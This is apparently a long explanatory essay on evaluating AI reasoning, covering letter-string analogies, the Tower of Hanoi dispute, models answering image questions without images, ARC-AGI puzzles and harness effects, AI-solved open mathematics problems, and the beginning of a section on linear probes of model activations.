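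Lewis and Mitchell objected that such puzzles are probably common in the training data, so they gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with an alphabet in a different order. Suppose the alphabet begins x, k, w, b, f. If "x k w" changes to "x k b", then "k w b" should change to "k w f". The relation is the same, but the solver has to look up the next letter in the new order. The models' accuracy fell on these puzzles, but people still did well, so the puzzles were not too hard for anyone to solve.

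Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the puzzles. A model that writes the right code must have identified the relation between the strings, so this is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could only repeat familiar analogies. Lewis and Mitchell's result also stands, since people needed no code. The models could find the relation but, without a tool, could not apply it as reliably as people. A test scored only on the final answer does not distinguish between these two abilities.

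In *PrologMCP* (2026), a model translates each logic problem into a program, which a logic engine then runs. On an ordinary sample, Claude reasoning in words scored 100% and OpenAI's o4-mini 99.8%. On a set of problems chosen to be awkward, their scores fell to 95% and 94%, while the translation method stayed nearly perfect.

The awkward problems combine "not" with facts that must be inferred. For example, the starting facts might not mention that Anne is kind, while one rule implies that she is and another applies to anyone who is not kind. The official answers check "not kind" only against the starting facts, so the second rule applies to Anne, although most readers would say it doesn't. The programs explicitly followed the official convention, so part of the models' lower score may reflect a different reading of "not" rather than a mistake in reasoning.

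### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, changed the size of problems but kept their rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles they used, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves. The other three puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river.

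Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on larger ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were usually well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers suggested that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

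Critics pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs, this can't be done in a boat that holds three people. The revised paper leaves out these cases. However, the models had already failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

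Another objection was that the models ran out of space. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks require more than 300,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. The revised paper therefore leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. The token limit does not explain the failures with eight disks, where the first mistake typically came around move 40. Output limits can be a problem in other tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that one model, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often exceeded its limit even on logic problems of moderate size. A score that counts unfinished answers as wrong would then partly measure the length of the answers.

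Critics also argued that long solutions give small errors more chances to occur. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of a perfect solution = p^(number of moves)

With p = 0.99, the chance of making every move correctly is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model is equally good at every step. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This only rules out errors caused by random choice, because a model can still make mistakes without it. A constant 1% error rate cannot explain the river puzzle, where Claude usually went wrong after about four moves.

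Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web than the Tower of Hanoi. On this view, an unfamiliar puzzle is hard for a model even if its solution is short. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, gives the example of a small network trained on a million sliding-tile puzzles. The network solved 99.9% of well-scrambled puzzles but failed on one that was a single move from completion, because random scrambling almost never produces such puzzles.

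The models also had no tools. A short program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and a person with a computer would probably write one. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded programs, comparing this to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. Their results therefore concern carrying out a long procedure unaided, and do not show that the models could not find the procedure.

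It still holds that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures and at some short but unfamiliar ones. Later results have weakened the suggestion of a fundamental barrier. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Those tasks depend more on finding an argument than on writing out hundreds of moves, so they do not show how many Tower of Hanoi disks a 2026 model can move without tools.

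### Questions about images that were never shown

Experimenters can also remove the part of the problem on which the answer should depend. Accuracy ought to fall, and a model that still scores well must be using something else. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with questions about pictures. (The study is unrelated to the one that called chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage.)

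Researchers first asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With instructions common in such tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it often named serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

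The models also kept much of their accuracy on standard tests. The table shows GPT-5.1's scores on three of these tests and the approximate score from random guessing.

| Test | With images | Without images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |

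Across six tests, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. The scores in the table are still far above chance, so the wording of the questions must contain many clues to the answers.

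Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists was misleading, because they were reading the X-rays while the model exploited patterns in the questions. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Melanie Mitchell, mentions an older example, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.

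GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it answered as if the image were there. Test designers who use such guesses to find questions that need no image will therefore miss some of them.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three tests, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The filter also removes good questions. With five options, three models guessing independently would eliminate 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions by luck. The remaining questions are also unusually likely to have misleading wording, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the filtered scores only to compare models, and they do not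 claim that models never use images.

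## Puzzles and games designed to be new to the model

An altered problem may be harder than the original, so a drop in accuracy is difficult to interpret. Test designers can avoid comparing altered problems with originals by inventing puzzles that each have their own rule and keeping them secret until the test. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

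Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human and be unable to learn draughts. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of the generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)]

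Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is more intelligent by this definition. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that efficiency matters because blind trial and error could solve any task with unlimited resources.

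ARC puzzles are designed to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and practice. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the solver gets only two to six examples of it. The rules use only ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same, so knowing facts or a language should give no advantage.

Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after the rule has acted. Here is a small invented puzzle of this type:

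- **Example 1.** Before: a red line of three cells and a single blue cell. After: only the red line.
- **Example 2.** Before: a red line of two cells and a green square of four cells. After: only the green square.
- **Test.** Before: a yellow line of five cells and a green square of four cells. After: ?

The first example fits both "keep the red object" and "keep the larger object". The second rules out "keep the red object", so the answer is the yellow line. The solver has to draw the whole output grid, with every cell correct.

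### From 0% to above 90%

Language models could hardly solve these puzzles at first. On the first test, ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). Specialised systems did better. ARC Prize (2024), which runs the tests and a yearly contest, reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

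ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Its designers left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. People with no training could solve all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the best of 15,154 contest entries scored 24%.

Commercial models then improved quickly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In ARC Prize's published results, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. Several models have scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

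Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware, so they took longer to catch up. ARC Prize released the 2026 contest results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed the 85% target.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that have several levels each. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

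The score for finishing a level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, with fewer actions earning more. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels on first sight. A typical person may therefore be unable to solve some of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

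The first scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI discusses, reached only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although GPT-5.6 had almost solved ARC-AGI-2.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

Some of that failure came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found two problems.

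The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the 25 public games roughly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% comes from a separate set of games that ARC Prize keeps private. These may be harder, since the same model scored lower on them with the official harness.

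Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the developer did not design them for the test, but he considers a harness that contains knowledge about the test unfair. ARC Prize now reports separate scores for its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves, and its Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories.

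| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. A higher-scoring run can also cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

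The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of long histories probably matters too.

The model still accounts for much of the progress. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction, it reached only 38.3%, on what seem to be the easier games.

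Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, which it used to track the game and plan its moves.

Engineers at NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a harness that combines lasting memory with tools and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls. They had first used AVO to speed up code for graphics chips. With it, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA compares this with a baseline of 30%, but that is the model's score on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses the games kept back from the public, so the gain from AVO is uncertain.

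A harness may work only on games like the ones its designers had in mind. In ARC Prize's technical report on ARC-AGI-3, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

### Which part does the generalising?

A score belongs to a whole system, and the part that adapts to a new puzzle differs from one system to the next.

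In test-time training, the system adjusts its weights by training on the examples in a new puzzle before answering. The system in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) does this with a small number of added weights. It also uses altered copies of puzzles, because rotating or reflecting a grid usually preserves the idea behind the rule.

Some networks do well with no earlier training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half. It trained on the practice puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The transformer learned a separate list of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule and shared the rest of its weights across all puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which won a prize in the 2025 contest, trains each network on only one puzzle. According to ARC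 Prize, it solved roughly 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

**A system can record what it learns in files while its model's weights stay fixed.** *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on a language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the permitted hardware. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects the results and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It can also save useful scripts there. Everything the system learns about a game is in those files and in the text the model is currently processing.

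The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The model's weights also contributed, because some submissions used versions already improved by reinforcement learning.

**A search can find the rule without any network.** Case and Danger built AlexNot, a purely symbolic system, to see how far this approach can go. It creates many short programs, keeps and varies the promising ones, and prefers those that best compress the examples. In effect, a program pays a price for each error and for its own length:

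cost of a program = errors on the examples + complexity of the program

In the invented puzzle, a program that stored the two output grids would reproduce them without error, but it would be long. The rule "keep the larger object" also reproduces them without error and is shorter, so it is preferred. It can also be applied to the test grid.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that the two approaches work better together than alone.

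AlexNot scores far below the best systems of 2026, but it shows that a program can solve some new puzzles without training on large amounts of data. It still needs prior knowledge, which its designers supplied by writing pattern detectors for basic ideas such as objects and movement. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues similarly takes the right list of features as given. A large language model presumably learns these basic ideas in training, which makes it harder to tell how much of a solution is new.

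These systems are strong evidence that something built on a language model can go beyond the model's training data. They are weaker evidence about what a network can do by itself, because even the Standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can produce the correct grid using a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Language models usually receive ARC grids as text, with a digit for each colour (1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow). In the invented puzzle, the rule "keep the object whose colour has the higher number" fits both examples and gives the right answer to the test. Someone looking at the coloured grids would have no reason to consider this rule, but a solver that used it would get the same score as one that used the intended rule, if only the output were scored.

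In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Melanie Mitchell's research group looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a collection of fairly easy puzzles in the ARC format, each built around one basic concept such as "inside and outside". They asked models for the rule as well as the output grid, then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, relied on a shortcut, or was wrong. They did the same with people.

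When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched human accuracy. But their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did, so accuracy alone overstated how well they understood the concepts. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy understated their understanding in these cases because they had found the right rule but failed to apply it, as in the earlier dispute over letter strings.

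One weakness of this method is that the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer. The models tested also date from 2025. Shortcuts should be harder to rely on in ARC-AGI-3, because a player with a wrong rule will soon see the game do something unexpected, and later levels build on earlier ones. Astra's efficient play suggests that its rules were mostly right for these games, though nobody has shown that they match the ones the designers intended.

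Critics differ on how much has changed. Melanie Mitchell said in a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty requires models of how the world works, and that language models did not yet seem to have this capacity. Gary Marcus, whose networks failed to copy odd numbers in 1998, was impressed by Astra in September. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed its symbolic models of the games and said they vindicated his long-standing view that AI needs such structures. He added that the key question is how robust this ability is, and that too little is known about how the system works to answer it.

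### Does practice make the puzzles familiar?

Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising their answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. There is good evidence that models have been trained on ARC material. ARC Prize (2025) found that one model used the correct ARC colours for the digits in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The Decoder describes how ARC, a test of human-like abstraction, was fast becoming a target for optimisation.

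Under Chollet's definition, such practice counts as experience, so the same accuracy after more practice is a sign of less intelligence. Readers cannot adjust the published scores for this, because the scores come with the cost of running each test but not the amount of related material in the training data.

Defenders can reply that ARC was always designed to include practice. It comes with public training puzzles, and Vakde notes that these contain every concept needed for the public evaluation puzzles. The solver still has to work out a new rule from a handful of examples. This is generalisation, but it may be closer to handling new combinations of familiar ideas than to learning something entirely new.

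Changing the format is a better test of whether the skill is general. In November 2026, the small model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Skill at grid puzzles evidently does not carry over to the games by itself. This may be because the games demand more or because these models were trained mainly on grids.

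The strongest models do well on both. This could reflect a general ability to learn, or practice on similar games in the months after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and we can't tell which from the scores. Success on games that nobody built as AI tests is slightly better evidence of a general ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and the model may have known a good deal about the original.

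ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal describes the new benchmark as a test of creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. Unsolved problems in mathematics already test something similar, and a model cannot have been trained on their solutions.

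## Open research problems solved by AI

AI systems solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that has consequences for how prime numbers are spaced. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) credits the proof of 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

People use such results to support three claims that need different evidence. The first, that the theorems are new, is well established. The second, that the methods are new, is true of some results. There is little evidence for the third, that the same ability would carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers.

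### What a checked proof establishes

Many of the proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A proof with a faulty step is therefore rejected even if its conclusion is true, whereas a solver can pass a puzzle test by drawing the right grid using the wrong rule.

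Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. To trust the result without reading every line, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, a requirement that Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out for a different proof. This check is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of an earlier result on the same subject is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

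A proof in Lean doesn't establish that the theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, as Live in the Future recounts.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source for an AI's solution. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes the accompanying dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denies having seen that research, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026).

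### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

When a model proves the opposite of what researchers had assumed, it is unlikely to have copied the proof from its training data. In October 2026, a model did this for a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n switches can be set so that they satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position.

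Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. People had found methods that avoid trying every setting, but the time these take still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can escape this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that every method needs at least about

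2^(c × n) steps

Researchers then used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard too.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps

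where C is another constant. What matters is the number that multiplies n in the exponent. The table shows it for C = 1, with logarithms to base 2.

| Number of switches | Multiplier of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 10/32 = 0.31 |

The multiplier shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any proposed c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks too slowly for the algorithm to be useful in practice. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day, and its algorithm beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10000 switches. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

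The models seem to have needed little help in finding the algorithms. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input, though presumably a person chose the problem. OpenAI's result took considerable human work afterwards, which 许 (2026) describes in the China Science Daily report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and checking the proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication.

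By 28 October, two other computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof, so specialists could understand the main idea quickly once they had it. These proofs don't establish how much of the idea was new, but nobody had published such an algorithm in the 27 years since Impagliazzo and Paturi stated the hypothesis.

The two companies also both proved on the same day in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound than OpenAI's, which suggests that the proofs differ. Luck is a poor explanation for two systems solving the same problems.

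### How many problems, and of what kind

djbinder tried to measure the scale of the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The count measures fame more than difficulty, and some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance.

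djbinder found no support for the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which computers are good at searching for. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's release of 6 October, where Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among 372 problems, or 21%.

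The distinction between finding a counterexample and proving a general statement may not mean much. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, points out that this required infinitely many counterexamples, which is close to proving a general statement.

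### Are the methods new?

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model behind the Erdős result had not invented anything fundamentally new. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools as known but their application to this problem as apparently new. Human experts may have missed the solution partly because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects more cases like this, because people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

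Several of the October results also combine known ideas in new settings. A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems, and calls the solutions deeply creative. This resembles what researchers studying small networks call compositional generalisation, since the solutions combine parts from the literature in a new way.

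Other proofs avoid an obstacle that had blocked earlier attempts. One concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. A suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions would have let them extend that result to fractions, but nobody had found one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need such a definition and instead uses two other new results from the same release.

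The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate for a new method. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz says the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes specialists had been using. This was a first reaction on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

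Demanding wholly new methods would also set a standard that few human theorems meet. Gasarch guesses that 99% of theorems use mathematics that was already known. An example is Sendov's conjecture, which concerns the points where a polynomial is zero and those where its slope is zero. The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier proved it for all polynomials of sufficiently high degree, without establishing how high, and others had proved it for degrees up to 8. In August 2026 Tao published a post presenting a "digestion" of a proof of the conjecture. Tao's earlier theorem was important although it left a gap, and closing such a gap is ordinary mathematical progress, whether a person or an AI does it.

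### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus objected to the October release on different grounds. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he accepts that the release could be a step towards general intelligence, but says it could equally be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed the system's architecture, its training data or how it used Lean.

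A checker can help in two ways. During training, a developer can have a model attempt endless artificial problems and reward only the proofs that pass, without anyone knowing the answers in advance. When the model then works on a real problem, a checker makes mass guessing worthwhile. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

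If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of being right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will be right. But only about three of the 1,000 will be right, and without a reliable way to check them the user won't know which three.

Some of the results involved a great deal of search. Anthropic describes how an employee who is not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, some months before the full proof. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a lesser result than the hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each, which rules out the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. Search on that scale is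 evidently not always necessary, though a few hours of computation still allow many discarded attempts.

Marcus also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate, but it can be estimated roughly. Fortnow (2026) says in *Open No More* that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and Leech and colleagues put the number of problems at about 4,000. They also report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or about 6% of those attempted. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs. A failure rate above 90% would be disastrous in a medical system, but it matters little in mathematics if a checker can identify the successes.

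In a smaller test in June, the number of problems was known from the start. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model correctly answered six or seven out of ten research-level questions in this test, the second round of First Proof. The rest of Marcus's complaint still applies. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten problems.

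In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) criticises people who respond to each AI success by naming something AI has not yet done, calling this a "neverending shell game". Aaronson writes of the October results that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the results are trivial or copied, but it does not address Marcus's question about generality, because a system could have excellent mathematical ideas and still depend on training that is possible only in mathematics.

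### Fields where answers are harder to check

Theoretical physics is an intermediate case, since its calculations have definite answers but usually no formal proofs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of these were first marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

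So the ability extends beyond problems with a Lean proof. But the questions were well defined and each had one correct answer, so developers could train a model on similar questions and reward it automatically. The results provide little evidence about tasks such as judging a historical argument or deciding which research question is worth asking. Success on the ARC-AGI-3 games also provides little evidence about these tasks, because a player soon finds out whether a move worked.

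Lean cannot check some mathematical work, such as explaining a proof to other people, and the models did this badly. Besides Impagliazzo's complaint about the ETH proof, Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, often cited irrelevant work, and did not explain how the proof got past known obstacles. One would expect this if training had rewarded little besides correctness, though the companies may simply not have spent much effort on the writing. However, when Moshkovitz asked Astra what one of the paper's main components achieved, the model worked out an answer from claims scattered throughout the text, without a proof checker to show which ones to combine.

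## Reading information from a network's internal activity

Besides testing a network's outputs, researchers can check whether its activations contain information about a property, such as whether a statement is true. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher takes four steps:

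1. Write many statements, about half of them true, and label each 1 (true) or 0 (false).
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one place, often a middle layer at the end of the statement. In a large model, this gives a list of several thousand numbers, h.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels with the formula below. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
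4. Test the formula on statements left out of step 3.

probability that the statement is true = sigmoid(w · h + b)

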